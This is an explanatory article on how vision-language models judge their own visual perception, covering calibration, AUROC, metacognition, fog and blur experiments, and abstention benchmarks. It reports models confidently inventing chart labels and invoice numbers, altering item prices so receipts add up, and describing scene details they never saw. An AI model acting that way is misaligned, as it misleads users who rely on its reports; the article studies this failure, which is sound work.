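# Do AI models know the limits of their own perception?

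## What it means for a model to know that it cannot see well

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images or video and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to read invoices, interpret charts and describe what a camera picks up. When an image is blurred, cut off or deceptive, many models still answer in the same confident wording they use for a clear one. Most experiments date from 2025 and 2026 that test whether a model can distinguish these unreliable answers from its reliable ones, and whether it tells the user.

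A user gives a model a blurry photo of a restaurant receipt and asks for the total. The second digit is smeared, so the amount could be $41.60 or $47.60, and nobody could tell which from the photo alone. The model replies "$47.60", just as it would with a sharp photo. Confusing such digits is an ordinary error. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Recognition to Reasoning*, tested models on 2,000 real receipts and found that a version of the open model Qwen3-VL mixed up digits such as 1 and 7 in invoice numbers.

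Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, deliberately created the same situation. They blurred one label in a chart, "Academic Funding", and asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 what it said. The model answered "Customer Support", which appears nowhere in the chart. Across their tests with unreadable labels, GPT-5.2 made up an answer in 96% of cases, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71%. The two models read clear figures about equally well. Both have since had successors, but the comparison shows that a model's skill with clear images doesn't determine how it handles unclear ones.

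### Why a misreading leaves no trace in the text

*Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes the usual design of these models. Software cuts the image into small square patches, and a vision encoder turns the patches into lists of numbers. A projector then maps those lists into the space that the language model uses for words, producing visual tokens. The language model then works as it does with text. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given the visual tokens, the question and whatever it has already written. It picks one token, usually the most likely one, and repeats the process.

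The reply includes the chosen token but not the probabilities behind it. Suppose the model gives 7 a probability of 55% and 1 a probability of 43% for the smeared digit, and writes 7. With a sharp photo, 7 might get 99%, and the reply would be identical. The reply expresses doubt only if the model goes on to write that it is unsure, which requires that information about the smear is still available at that later step and that training has made such remarks likely.

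A model's knowledge of language widens the gap between what it saw and what it writes. Tang and Shin point out that "Calories" almost always follows "Nutrition Facts", and that a model can complete "Dosage" on a blurred medicine bottle when some of the letters are illegible. This helps a good deal with words, but English gives no basis for choosing between $41.60 and $47.60, and the model fills in the digit anyway. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), on the transcription of historical Uruguayan documents, describes reliance on language patterns as a possible liability when the page is badly degraded.

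Resolution also limits what a model can read. Tang and Shin had people film an object with text on it while walking backwards for about eight seconds, and the median height of the text shrank from 28 pixels to 11. Reading in such everyday scenes began to fail when the text was around 20 pixels high. Qwen3-VL, the model they fine-tuned, uses patches 16 pixels wide, so by the end of the walk a whole letter is smaller than one patch.

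Written-out reasoning does not necessarily expose the error either. In an example from *Do You See Me* (2025), a model counts the dots in a row of boxes, gets at least one count wrong, and then correctly adds its counts to get seven. A reader who checks only the reasoning would find no error. Some tests also leave the model no room to express doubt. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) includes a prompt for the total on a receipt that requires a dollar sign and a whole number and ends "Directly output the answer only, without any explanation." A bare number in reply to that prompt is weak evidence that the model had no doubts.

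### Four ways a visual judgment can fail

**Degraded evidence** is present in the image but damaged by blur, fog, low contrast or low resolution. Some of it can still support an answer. In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore sort the characters in damaged documents into clear ones, partly obscured ones that a person could still make out, and unrecognizable ones. They want a model to transcribe the first two kinds and leave a space for the third. Similarly, Oamen and colleagues expect a model to work out a bar's value when the number on it is blurred but the axis still shows its height. A model that refused every blurred picture would fail both tests.

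**Missing evidence** is evidence that the image or video doesn't contain, for example because the bottom of a receipt is torn off, a hand covers the total, or the video stops before the ball lands. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro often invented a plausible invoice number when a receipt had none. When the total was missing, models sometimes added up the items and entered the sum. The sum may be correct, but the model has presented a number it calculated as one it read.

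**Misleading evidence** is clear enough to read but suggests a wrong answer. It can be in the image, as when the smaller of two boxes looks larger because it is nearer the camera, or in the accompanying text. Oamen and colleagues rewrote figure captions to include two or three false claims, and asked questions that assumed a bar's value was about 20 when it was 14. Gemini 3.1 Pro was misled least, scoring 0.91 out of 1. Microsoft's small Phi-4 Multimodal scored 0.05 on the false captions, which means that its descriptions nearly always followed the caption even though the image contradicted it.

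In the last case, the photo is sharp and complete, but **the model misreads it**. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe one model that mistook a form's print time for its date of issue and another that gave a person's name where the form asked for the company. In their four published examples, the models reported 80% to 95% confidence in the wrong value. Wang and colleagues also found models changing an item's price so that the items would add up to the printed total.

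These differences matter for self-knowledge because they affect where a model could find signs that its answer may be wrong. If a receipt is smeared, anyone can see that the total is doubtful, and in principle so can the model. When a model misreads a sharp receipt, nothing in the photo reveals the error, so the model would have to detect some irregularity in its own processing or check the answer another way.

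### Where self-knowledge could show up

The most direct source is **stated confidence**, which a model expresses in words or as a number when asked. Jin and colleagues had models return a whole number from 0 to 100 beside every value they extracted from an invoice. This works with any model, but the model generates the number one token at a time, like the rest of its reply, and may have learned it from how people write about confidence.

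**Answer probability** is the probability that the model's output distribution gives to its answer. An answer usually consists of several tokens, so researchers have to combine their probabilities. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) uses the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n token probabilities. This can hide a single doubtful token. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.55 and 0.98, the geometric mean is about 0.81. The method also requires access to token probabilities, which only two of the six proprietary models that Kim and Moon tested return.

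When a company withholds them, a researcher can ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Jin and colleagues tried this with five samples per document and found it no better overall than the models' stated confidence. Repetition exposes an error only if the answer changes, and many of the models' errors were the same in all five samples.

A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that can be trained to predict a model's errors from its internal activations, a long list of numbers h. It computes a weighted sum w·h + b, which a standard function turns into a probability of error. A researcher fits the weights on questions with known answers, then tests the probe on new ones. If the probe predicts errors well, the activations carry information about them. This does not show that the model uses that information, because the researcher built the probe that extracts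 it.

Finally, **abstention** means that the model declines to answer because the evidence or its own ability is insufficient. Whether it abstains depends on what it has to gain or lose as well as on what it can tell about its own answer. For example, Wang and colleagues trained their receipt reader with a reward scheme that treats missing and present values differently. If the receipt lacks a value, a blank scores 0.3 and an invented value scores −0.5, which discourages made-up invoice numbers. If the receipt contains the value, the model's answer scores between 0 and 1, according to how well it matches, and a blank scores 0. A model that is sure there is a total but cannot read it therefore never loses by guessing, and could always guess at a smeared digit even if it had excellent information about how well it sees.

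### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be good or bad in two separate respects. **Calibration** is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers to which a calibrated model gives 80%, 80% are right. The usual measure is the **expected calibration error**, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

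ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the number of all answers. Zero is perfect.

**Discrimination** is how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The usual measure is the **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a signal ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. For confidence, the positive cases are right answers and the negative cases are wrong ones. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

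A model could report 90% confidence in each of 100 answers and get 90 of them right. Its ECE would be exactly zero, because all its answers fall into one group where confidence and accuracy are both 90%. Its AUROC would be 0.5, because all 90 × 10 = 900 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties. Its confidence would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help find the ten wrong answers.

A second model also gets 90 right, but assigns 60% confidence to each of those and 50% to each of the ten errors. Its ECE is very poor, at 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.41, but its AUROC is 1. Someone with a record of past results could easily correct this model by reading "60%" as "right" and "50%" as "wrong". Relabelling can't fix the first model, because it assigns the same confidence to every answer. A user who wants to know which answers to check therefore needs discrimination more than calibration, and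 a low ECE alone is little evidence of discrimination.

Real systems fall between these extremes. On three collections of business documents, Jin and colleagues measured AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.74 for stated confidence. Even at 0.74, a wrong value gets higher confidence than a correct one in roughly one pair in four. Discrimination also determines how well selective prediction works. In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, so it gives fewer answers (lower coverage) to get a lower error rate among them (lower risk).

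### Judging the question and judging one's own answer

Psychologists call this sort of self-assessment metacognition and have studied it for decades. John Flavell's 1979 article in *American Psychologist* gave the field its classic definition. Kim and Moon stress that this definition includes knowing one's strengths and weaknesses across kinds of tasks as well as judging single answers. In 1990 Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens divided metacognition into monitoring, in which a person assesses how their own thinking is going, and control, in which they act on that assessment, for instance by studying longer or giving up. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language models, keeps the same division. Under it, a model's stated confidence is a report of monitoring, and abstention is an act of control.

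Methods for measuring metacognition depend on distinguishing first-order from second-order judgments, which psychologists also call type 1 and type 2. "The total is $47.60" is a first-order judgment about a receipt, while "My reading of the total is probably right" is a second-order judgment about the answer. "This photo is blurred" is also first-order, because it is about the photo. A model could learn that it is often wrong about blurred photos and lower its confidence whenever it detects blur. Its confidence would then track its accuracy to some degree, even though the model had judged only how hard the question looked and had not examined its answer. Similarly, people often judge how well they have memorized something by how familiar it feels.

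In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) explain why first-order and second-order sensitivity are hard to measure separately. If a person chooses between two options purely by chance, half the answers are right, but nothing in the person's mind could distinguish them from the wrong ones. First-order sensitivity is then zero, so second-order sensitivity must be zero too. In general, better perception makes better self-assessment possible, so a weak model may get a low AUROC for its confidence simply because it sees badly.

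Psychologists correct for this with a quantity called meta-d′. The ordinary d′ measures how well a person tells the options apart. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal self-observer would need to produce the person's confidence ratings. A ratio of meta-d′ to d′ near 1 means that the person's confidence draws on all the information behind the answers, and a lower ratio means that some of it went unused. Few studies of vision-language models apply this correction, and without it, one model's AUROC is not directly comparable with that of a much more accurate model.

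A stricter idea is **privileged access**, meaning information about a model's own state that an outsider given the same input could not obtain. If a second model or a person can look at the smeared receipt and predict the error equally well, the first model's doubt shows no special knowledge of itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, treat privileged access as necessary but not sufficient for introspection. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations passes a threshold. The rule has access to the inside of the model and may well be accurate, but it does not represent the model's states as states. A warning based on visible blur is still useful to someone with a receipt, even if it involves no privileged access. Privileged access is needed when the model misreads a sharp image, and for any claim that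 a model introspects, which also requires stricter tests.

### Why perception is still the weak point

This matters partly because the best models still make visual mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to get all four variants right on each of four tries, 16 answers in all.

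An AI judge attributed 73% of wrong answers across all 18 models to visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of the errors, and miscounted objects 23%. Extra reasoning did little to reduce them. When Kelly and colleagues lowered the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistent success fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but by only 3 on visual tasks. The questions were deliberately chosen to be hard, because at least one earlier model had to get each one wrong, and most of the pictures are AI-generated. The figures are therefore better evidence of where models remain weak than of how often they make mistakes in everyday use. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses.

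OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable model in the exam, scores 97.8% on a single try, 97.9% if one success in four tries is enough, and 97.5% if all four must succeed. So when it misses a question, it nearly always misses it on all four tries. Checking whether its repeated answers disagree would not expose these errors, for the same reason that repeated sampling failed on invoices, so any warning would have to come from another source.

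Kelly and colleagues also checked whether the wrong answers contained a hedge. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of their wrong answers, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. A second AI judge found lower rates, in the same order. Nobody labelled the right answers, so the AUROC of these hedges is unknown. If Anthropic's models hedged equally often when they were right, it would be 0.5, and a hedge would carry no information. If they never hedged when they were right, it would be only about 0.70, because 61% of their wrong answers contained no hedge.

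## Photographs degraded by fog and murky water

A model's uncertainty is useful only if it rises as the evidence gets worse. Fog is a good test of this because researchers can add it to a clear photo in measured amounts and calculate how much of the scene is still visible. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) added fog to 1,000 photos from COCO, a large public collection of everyday scenes. They drew a red box around one object in each photo and asked five open models, with 2 to 5 billion parameters, to identify it from four options at eight levels of fog. Two of the models were tested on only the first 400 or 600 photos.

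### How much of the scene gets through

Fog dims the light from an object and adds a pale glow of its own. For each pixel, Fauzan and Surya mixed the two:

I = J × t + 0.8 × (1 − t), where t = exp(−3.912 z / V)

J is the pixel's brightness in the clear photo, I is its brightness in fog, and 0.8 is the brightness of the fog on a scale from 0 to 1. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It depends on the distance to the object, z, and on the visibility, V. Visibility is the distance at which a black object keeps only 2% of its contrast. The constant 3.912 follows from that definition, because t must be 0.02 when z equals V, and exp(−3.912) is 0.02.

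The sweep starts at a visibility of 250 m and halves it at each step until it reaches 1.95 m. The median scene depth in these photos is 13.8 m. At a visibility of 62.5 m, the fraction of light t that reaches the camera from an object at that depth is exp(−3.912 × 13.8 / 62.5), or about 0.42, so the object looks washed out but is easy to recognize. When visibility drops to 15.6 m, t is only 0.03. At 7.8 m it is 0.001, too little to shift a pixel by one step in an ordinary 8-bit image. Nearer objects fade less, and one that is 4 m away still gets 13% of its light through at a visibility of 7.8 m.

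COCO doesn't record distances, so Fauzan and Surya used another model, Depth Anything V2, to estimate them. If all its estimates were twice the true distances, every visibility in the results would also be twice its true value. The figures in metres are therefore rough, but an error like this wouldn't change the ratio of two visibilities. The simulated fog is simpler than real fog, which can be patchy and blurs what it covers. No people took the test, so nobody knows at what visibility a person would start to fail.

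The underwater version uses the same formula, but each colour fades at its own rate. Pure water absorbs red light about 28 times as strongly as blue, and Fauzan and Surya scaled up this absorption until the scene disappeared. They did not simulate floating particles, so the result looks more like a very deep, clear ocean than a muddy river.

### Accuracy collapses while confidence hardly moves

These are the results for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-2B, in fog. The last row is a control in which a plain grey image replaces the photo and only the red box remains.

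| Visibility | Light from 13.8 m | Accuracy | Answer probability | Stated confidence | Picks "too unclear" | Picks "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo | 100% | 99% | 100% | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| 62.5 m | 42% | 97% | 99% | 95% | 8% | 1% |
| 31.3 m | 18% | 92% | 97% | 94% | 18% | 3% |
| 15.6 m | 3% | 74% | 91% | 93% | 44% | 19% |
| 7.8 m | 0.1% | 38% | 82% | 90% | 85% | 53% |
| 1.95 m | none | 25% | 81% | 90% | 93% | 64% |
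| Grey image | none | 26% | 82% | 90% | 85% | 45% |

Fauzan and Surya summarize the lag between accuracy and confidence as a **blind-spot width**:

W = log10(V_acc / V_aware)

V_acc is the visibility at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its clear-photo value to chance. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the halfway accuracy is 62%, and interpolating between the measured levels gives a V_acc of 12.4 m. V_aware is the visibility at which confidence has fallen halfway to the same chance level. W compares the two. It is 0 when they are equal, 1 when visibility must become ten times worse than V_acc before confidence reaches its halfway point, and negative when confidence reaches its halfway point before accuracy does.

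Qwen3-VL-2B's answer probability never falls below 80%, so it never reaches the halfway point of about 63%. The end of the sweep therefore gives only a lower bound for W of log10(12.4 / 1.95), or 0.80, which is a factor of about 6.3 in visibility. Thicker fog would not have lowered the probability to 63%, since the model still gives its answers an average probability of 82% on the grey image, which contains no trace of the scene.

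Three of the other models behave similarly, with lower bounds on W between 0.79 and 0.86. In the thickest fog, Gemma-4-E2B's stated confidence averages 100%, but its accuracy is 29%. SmolVLM2 is the exception. Its answer probability falls along with its accuracy (W = 0.07), but it is underconfident even on clear photos, where its answer probability averages 70% and its accuracy is 85%. Under water, Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy is halfway down at 22.1 m and W is at least 1.05. This bound is larger because accuracy falls earlier in a sweep that ends at the same 1.95 m, so it doesn't mean water is the worse case for confidence.

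Rewording the request for a confidence rating did not help much. On 300 of the photos, Fauzan and Surya told Qwen3-VL-2B to give a low number if the image was too unclear to be sure. In the thickest fog, its stated confidence then averaged 96%, compared with 90% for the ordinary request. Qwen3-VL-4B's stated confidence fell from 95% to 61% without such an instruction, but its accuracy by then was 31%.

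### A good ranking with a bad average

Averages like these don't measure discrimination, which is very good at first for Qwen3-VL-2B. The AUROC of its answer probability is 0.98 at 62.5 m and 0.89 at 15.6 m, where about a quarter of its answers are wrong. A user who checked the least probable answers first would quickly find most of the errors. At 1.95 m the AUROC is 0.53, barely better than guessing.

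That last figure is not evidence of poor self-knowledge, because with the scene gone the model can only guess, and Fleming and Lau's point about chance answers applies. But a model that could tell it was guessing should give every answer about 25% confidence. Qwen3-VL-2B gives them 81%, so its failure in thick fog is entirely that its confidence is too high overall.

Fauzan and Surya pooled this model's 8,000 answers at the four murkiest levels of fog and water. About half of them, 4,112, had a probability of at least 90%, but only 45% of those were right. A probability threshold that would work well in haze therefore lets through many errors in fog.

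Answer probability measures how strongly a model favours an answer, whatever the reason. Even without the picture, the question and the options can favour one answer. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) studied how blur affects answers about pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. In seven open models, the strongest blur, applied at the image size the model receives, lowered the share of answers that followed the image by 20 to 48 percentage points, and the models shifted to the answer that fit expectations. Clarity explained only a small part of the variation between individual pictures, but the direction of the effect was consistent and also held for three commercial models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

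### How the option to decline is worded

In a separate run, Fauzan and Surya added "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" as a fifth option. Qwen3-VL-2B chose it more often as the fog thickened, and its use of the option reached the halfway point at about 14 m, slightly before its accuracy did (W = −0.06). When the fifth option was "I don't know", the halfway point came at about 8 m, after the one for accuracy (W = 0.18). Under water, the model never chose "I don't know" for more than 30% of the questions, even when its accuracy was at chance.

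The effect of the wording varies widely between models. Gemma-4-E2B and Qwen3-VL-4B declined to answer at about the right visibility with either wording, but SmolVLM2 chose "too unclear" for 96% of perfectly clear photos.

Fauzan and Surya conclude that an abstain option is "a cue, not a capability", but their results only partly support this. The option was worded the same way at every fog level, yet Qwen3-VL-2B chose it for 1% of the clear photos and 85% of those at 7.8 m, so information about the fog must have affected its answers. SmolVLM2's abstentions, by contrast, were almost entirely due to the wording.

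The option that names the reason expresses a judgment about the photo, like "This photo is blurred", which a simple fog detector could also make. "I don't know" is closer to a judgment about oneself, and Qwen3-VL-2B does worse with that option. At 15.6 m, the model declines 44% of the questions when it is given the option that names the reason, and gets 26% wrong when it has to answer. These are averages over all the photos, so they don't show whether the declined questions include the ones it would have got wrong.

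A test could separate cue from awareness a little further by offering the model a false reason, such as that a foggy photo is too dark. Removing the option is a less clean test. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) degrades medical images in 14 steps until they are black, and compares answers with and without an "I don't know" option. The paper cautions that removing the option also changes the prompt and the possible answers, so it interprets the difference as sensitivity to being offered the chance to abstain and draws no conclusion about the mechanism.

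Yes/no questions gave a much worse result. Fauzan and Surya asked about each of the same red boxes twice, in the form "Is the object inside the red box a bicycle?", once naming the true category and once a false one. In the thickest fog, Qwen3-VL-2B answered "No" every time, with an answer probability of 100%. "No" was correct for half the questions, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. The model could again answer that the image was too unclear, but it did so for only 1% of the questions at 7.8 m and 0% at 1.95 m. The other confident models did so for at most 10% of the questions at 7.8 m.

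A "No" may mean "I can't see a bicycle there", which would be true in fog. But someone who asks a camera system whether there is a person on the road will take "No" to mean that the road is clear. The same ambiguity arises with X-rays. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) replaced every chest X-ray with the same photo of a cat. When asked whether a finding was present, several models that normally use the image said "No" whenever they answered. One of them, Gemma-4-26B, usually declined to answer, most often explaining that there was no chest.

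InternVL3.5-2B's stated confidence depends heavily on the type of question. In the thickest fog, where the model can see nothing of the object, its stated confidence is 93% when it chooses among four objects and 40% when it answers a yes/no question about the same photos.

### Blank images

The grey image was mainly a check on whether models could guess the object from the shape of the box or from the options, which would keep their accuracy above chance. In a smaller pilot, accuracy on blank images was below chance because models were too likely to guess the wrong options. Fauzan and Surya then chose wrong options that were about as common as the right ones. In the main study, all five models scored 24% to 30% on the grey image and 25% to 29% on a clear photo of a different scene.

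A blank image is also the easiest test of whether a model notices that it can't see. Given the "too unclear" option, Qwen3-VL-2B declined 85% of the questions on the grey image, and the other four models declined all of them. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that, without a listed option, the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 73% of questions about an entirely black image, and 73% to 75% when the image was white, noisy or grey. That model is larger and the questions are different, but the contrast suggests that models decline much more often when declining is a listed option.

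Newer models also answer questions about images they haven't been given. When researchers removed the images and videos from the questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%. Asked what had probably created a muddy channel and what visible evidence supported this, the model described exposed roots and uprooted trees that it had not seen. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on three sets of questions with the images missing. Accuracy on all three was lower when the prompt said there was no image and asked for a best guess than when it didn't mention the omission. The instruction to guess may have affected accuracy in other ways, but the reminder would probably have made less difference if the model had already been treating the image as absent.

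### Food photos taken badly

About two months before the fog study, in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) compared models' stated confidence with their answer probabilities on photos with the kinds of damage phone cameras cause. He showed 100 food photos to two small models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, and asked them to choose the right dish from four options. Each photo appeared clean and with six types of damage (compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt and loss of resolution), each at three levels, for a total of 19 conditions and 3,800 answers.

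Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence was between 87% and 90% in every condition. SmolVLM gave a usable confidence number in only one of 15 attempts, and otherwise replied with just the name of a dish. Qwen2-VL-2B's answer probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than its stated confidence did, with an AUROC of up to 0.99. That top figure is less reliable because the conditions that produced it had only one or two wrong answers out of 100. In the five conditions with 7 to 13 errors, the gap was still large, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.96 for answer probability and 0.50 to 0.69 for stated confidence. SmolVLM's answer probability was less predictive of whether it was right, and in several conditions Ferdous could not distinguish it from chance.

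Both models failed in severe low light, which left 15% of the brightness and added noise. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy dropped from 99% to 22%, but its stated confidence fell by only 3 points and its answer probability by 6. The AUROC of its answer probability was 0.62, with an interval that included 0.5. SmolVLM got 42% right, with an AUROC of 0.54.

The size of that collapse is uncertain. When Ferdous retested Qwen2-VL-2B in *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), with the same kind of photos and the same low-light settings, it got 60% right. He had changed the scoring to accept a bare "Beignets" as an answer even without the requested format, which may explain part of the difference. If the first study marked some correct replies as wrong, it also understated how well answer probability finds errors.

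The second study includes a 7-billion-parameter version of the model, compressed to 4 bits per parameter to fit on a cheap graphics card. Averaged over all conditions, the AUROC of its answer probability was 0.98, compared with 0.69 for its stated confidence. In severe low light, the model got 80% right, and its answer probability still had an AUROC of 0.89. Ferdous set a threshold on clean photos so that the model would answer 90% of them, then applied it to the dark ones. The model answered only 39% of those and made no errors. However, compression lowered the AUROC of the small model's answer probability from 0.95 to 0.80, while barely changing its accuracy.

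This threshold held and the one in the fog did not, probably because more evidence was left in the dark images. The larger model could still recognize four out of five dishes in the dark. Nearly all of Ferdous's conditions also left some evidence intact, and in the first study only severe low light pushed Qwen2-VL-2B below 87%. In both studies, answer probability separates good answers from bad ones while some evidence survives. Fauzan and Surya degraded their images until no evidence was left, and at that point the average probability stayed high with no basis in the image.

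Standard tests can miss that region completely. ImageNet-C, a common set of image corruptions, includes fog at five severities. Fauzan and Surya matched these by contrast to visibilities between 110 m and 55 m, and all five models stayed within 5 points of their accuracy on clear photos. Blur and noise can also disappear before a model receives the image. Vankadaru and DuTell found almost no effect on three models when they blurred the full-size picture, because the software then shrank it, which removed most of the blur. Blurring the picture after shrinking it did have an effect.

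### Larger and more recent models

None of this shows how the best current models behave in fog. *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 models on medical images with 18 kinds of damage, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which now have successors. It asked each question ten times, measured confidence by how often the answers agreed, and found that overconfidence grew as the images got worse. But radiologists had set the damage levels so that a diagnosis remained possible, and accuracy fell by only about 3 points on average, so much of the overconfidence must already have been present with clean images.

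In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) study degradation that users can't see. Online services shrink large photos before the model receives them. A car 20 pixels wide in a drone photo of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels is about 6 pixels wide when it reaches Claude. The smaller photo still looks sharp, so the model can't use blur or haze to tell that detail has been lost.

Vohra and Xu asked 601 questions about small objects in large photos, and sent each photo both whole and cut into as many as nine tiles. If a model was right with the tiles and wrong with the whole photo, shrinking the whole photo had probably removed the detail. In those cases, two Claude 5.5 models and two Gemini models chose "The image does not show enough detail to tell" about half the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.8 Flash gave a wrong answer with at least 70% confidence in 48% and 43% of the cases, compared with 9%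 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The Claude models gave wrong answers about as often, but stated less confidence in them.

The option in this study names the reason, as the more successful option in the fog study did, so the same doubt about cues applies. All the models ran at low reasoning effort. Still, Claude's stated confidence was useful as a warning, while that of the small open models mostly was not, which suggests that useless stated confidence is not a fixed property of vision-language models. Researchers have also trained models on noisy images to improve their stated confidence. But Kim and Moon found that even Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not forecast its losses on degraded images any better than the average loss of other models did.

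Vohra and Xu also printed random five-character codes too small to survive the shrinking. No model read any of them, and few claimed to. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reported high confidence in 98% of these cases, but in every one of those replies the model had said that the code was unreadable, and it was confident about that. If the study had recorded only the confidence ratings, these accurate replies would have looked like those of the small models in fog and counted among the worst. Free-text replies can be even harder to classify, since a model may mention the blur and then name a value anyway. Oamen and colleagues therefore score separately whether a model admits that it can't see clearly and whether it invents a value.

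The Claude models' uncertain replies were a good enough guide to which photos needed to be sent as tiles. Vohra and Xu calculated the accuracy of a system that sent each photo whole and used tiles only when the reply was unsure. Claude Sonnet 5.5 would get 82.9% right, compared with 83.5% if every photo were sent as tiles and 72.4% if none were. The Gemini models would score 2.7 to 3.7 points lower than if every photo were tiled, because they gave confident replies about too many of the details they had missed.

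## Videos that hide or cut off the outcome

A video can lack the one moment that settles a question while everything else in it stays sharp, as when a ball rolls behind a wall or the recording ends while a die is still tumbling. Fog, by contrast, removes detail gradually, so there is no exact point at which a model should stop answering. In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) tested 16 models on 1,404 matched pairs of questions about simulated videos, with one question in each pair answerable and the other not. They conclude that models represent the missing evidence internally and fail only to express it. Their behavioral results are clear, but their evidence about what happens inside the models is weaker than this conclusion suggests.

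### The same event with and without its outcome

The three researchers, then all at Meta, generated the videos in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that records the true outcome of every scene. In 202 pairs, one video shows the outcome and the other has an opaque object blocking it. In another 500 pairs, the second video stops before the outcome. These outcomes are chaotic, meaning they depend so heavily on tiny differences in position and speed that nobody could work them out from the frames shown. For example, a ball drops towards a seesaw between two bins, and the question is whether it ended up in the left bin, the right bin or somewhere else.

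The remaining 702 pairs use the complete video both times and change the question. Of the unanswerable questions, 202 ask for a detail that the video can't show, and 500 are absurd, such as "What is the weight of the red color?" These pairs are useful for the later experiments because differences in the picture can't reveal which version is unanswerable.

Three AI judges see only the text of each model's free-form reply and vote on whether it abstains and whether its answer matches the simulator. The judges usually agree with each other, but their instructions are debatable. A reply such as "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left" counts as an answer, so a hedged guess about a cut video is scored as a failure. An answer of "neither" can count as abstaining. In one published example, a Qwen3-VL model predicts that the ball "will not enter either bin". Pramono and colleagues describe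 this as correct hesitation, although it is a definite prediction.

### A score that requires both answering and abstaining

A model that declines everything would catch every unanswerable question, and one that declines nothing could still be very accurate on the rest. To reward neither, Pramono and colleagues use the Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score:

PECS = accuracy × max(0, correct abstention − false abstention)

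Accuracy is the share of answerable questions that the model gets right. Correct abstention is the share of unanswerable questions it declines, and false abstention is the share of answerable ones it declines. A model that always abstains has zero accuracy, and the difference in the brackets is also zero (100% − 100%). A model that never abstains scores zero even if it gets every answerable question right, because the difference is 0% − 0%. Abstaining at random doesn't help either, since it raises both rates equally.

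Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with the default prompt. It got 63% of the answerable questions right, declined 49% of the unanswerable ones and wrongly declined 1.5%. Multiplying these averages gives about 0.30, but its reported PECS is 0.292 because Pramono and colleagues calculate PECS separately for the four sets of pairs (0.306, 0.293, 0.222 and 0.347) and average the results. This lowers the score slightly because the model abstained most often (70%) on the set where it was least accurate (50%).

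PECS measures whether a model can tell that a video lacks the answer, not whether it can tell that it reads the video badly. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the models correctly named the colour on top of a die in only 25.5% of the complete videos, when guessing among six colours would give 16.7%. A model that recognized how poorly it reads dice would also decline many of the questions about complete videos, which would lower its PECS.

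### Permission to say "I don't know"

The default prompt doesn't mention abstaining. A second version adds that if the evidence is insufficient, the model should not guess and should respond "I don't know". This one addition changes the results a great deal. Here are eight of the 16 models:

| Model | Correct abstention, default | Correct abstention, permitted | False abstention, permitted | PECS, default | PECS, permitted |
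|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 78% | 4.3% | 0.292 | 0.467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 30% | 86% | 4.9% | 0.197 | 0.568 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct (235B) | 38% | 66% | 2.8% | 0.246 | 0.441 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% | 64% | 1.7% | 0.126 | 0.447 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3% | 34% | 0.9% | 0.018 | 0.224 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28% | 39% | 8.9% | 0.142 | 0.155 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 76% | 25.6% | 0.160 | 0.215 |
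| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 35% | 46% | 12.7% | 0.079 | 0.101 |

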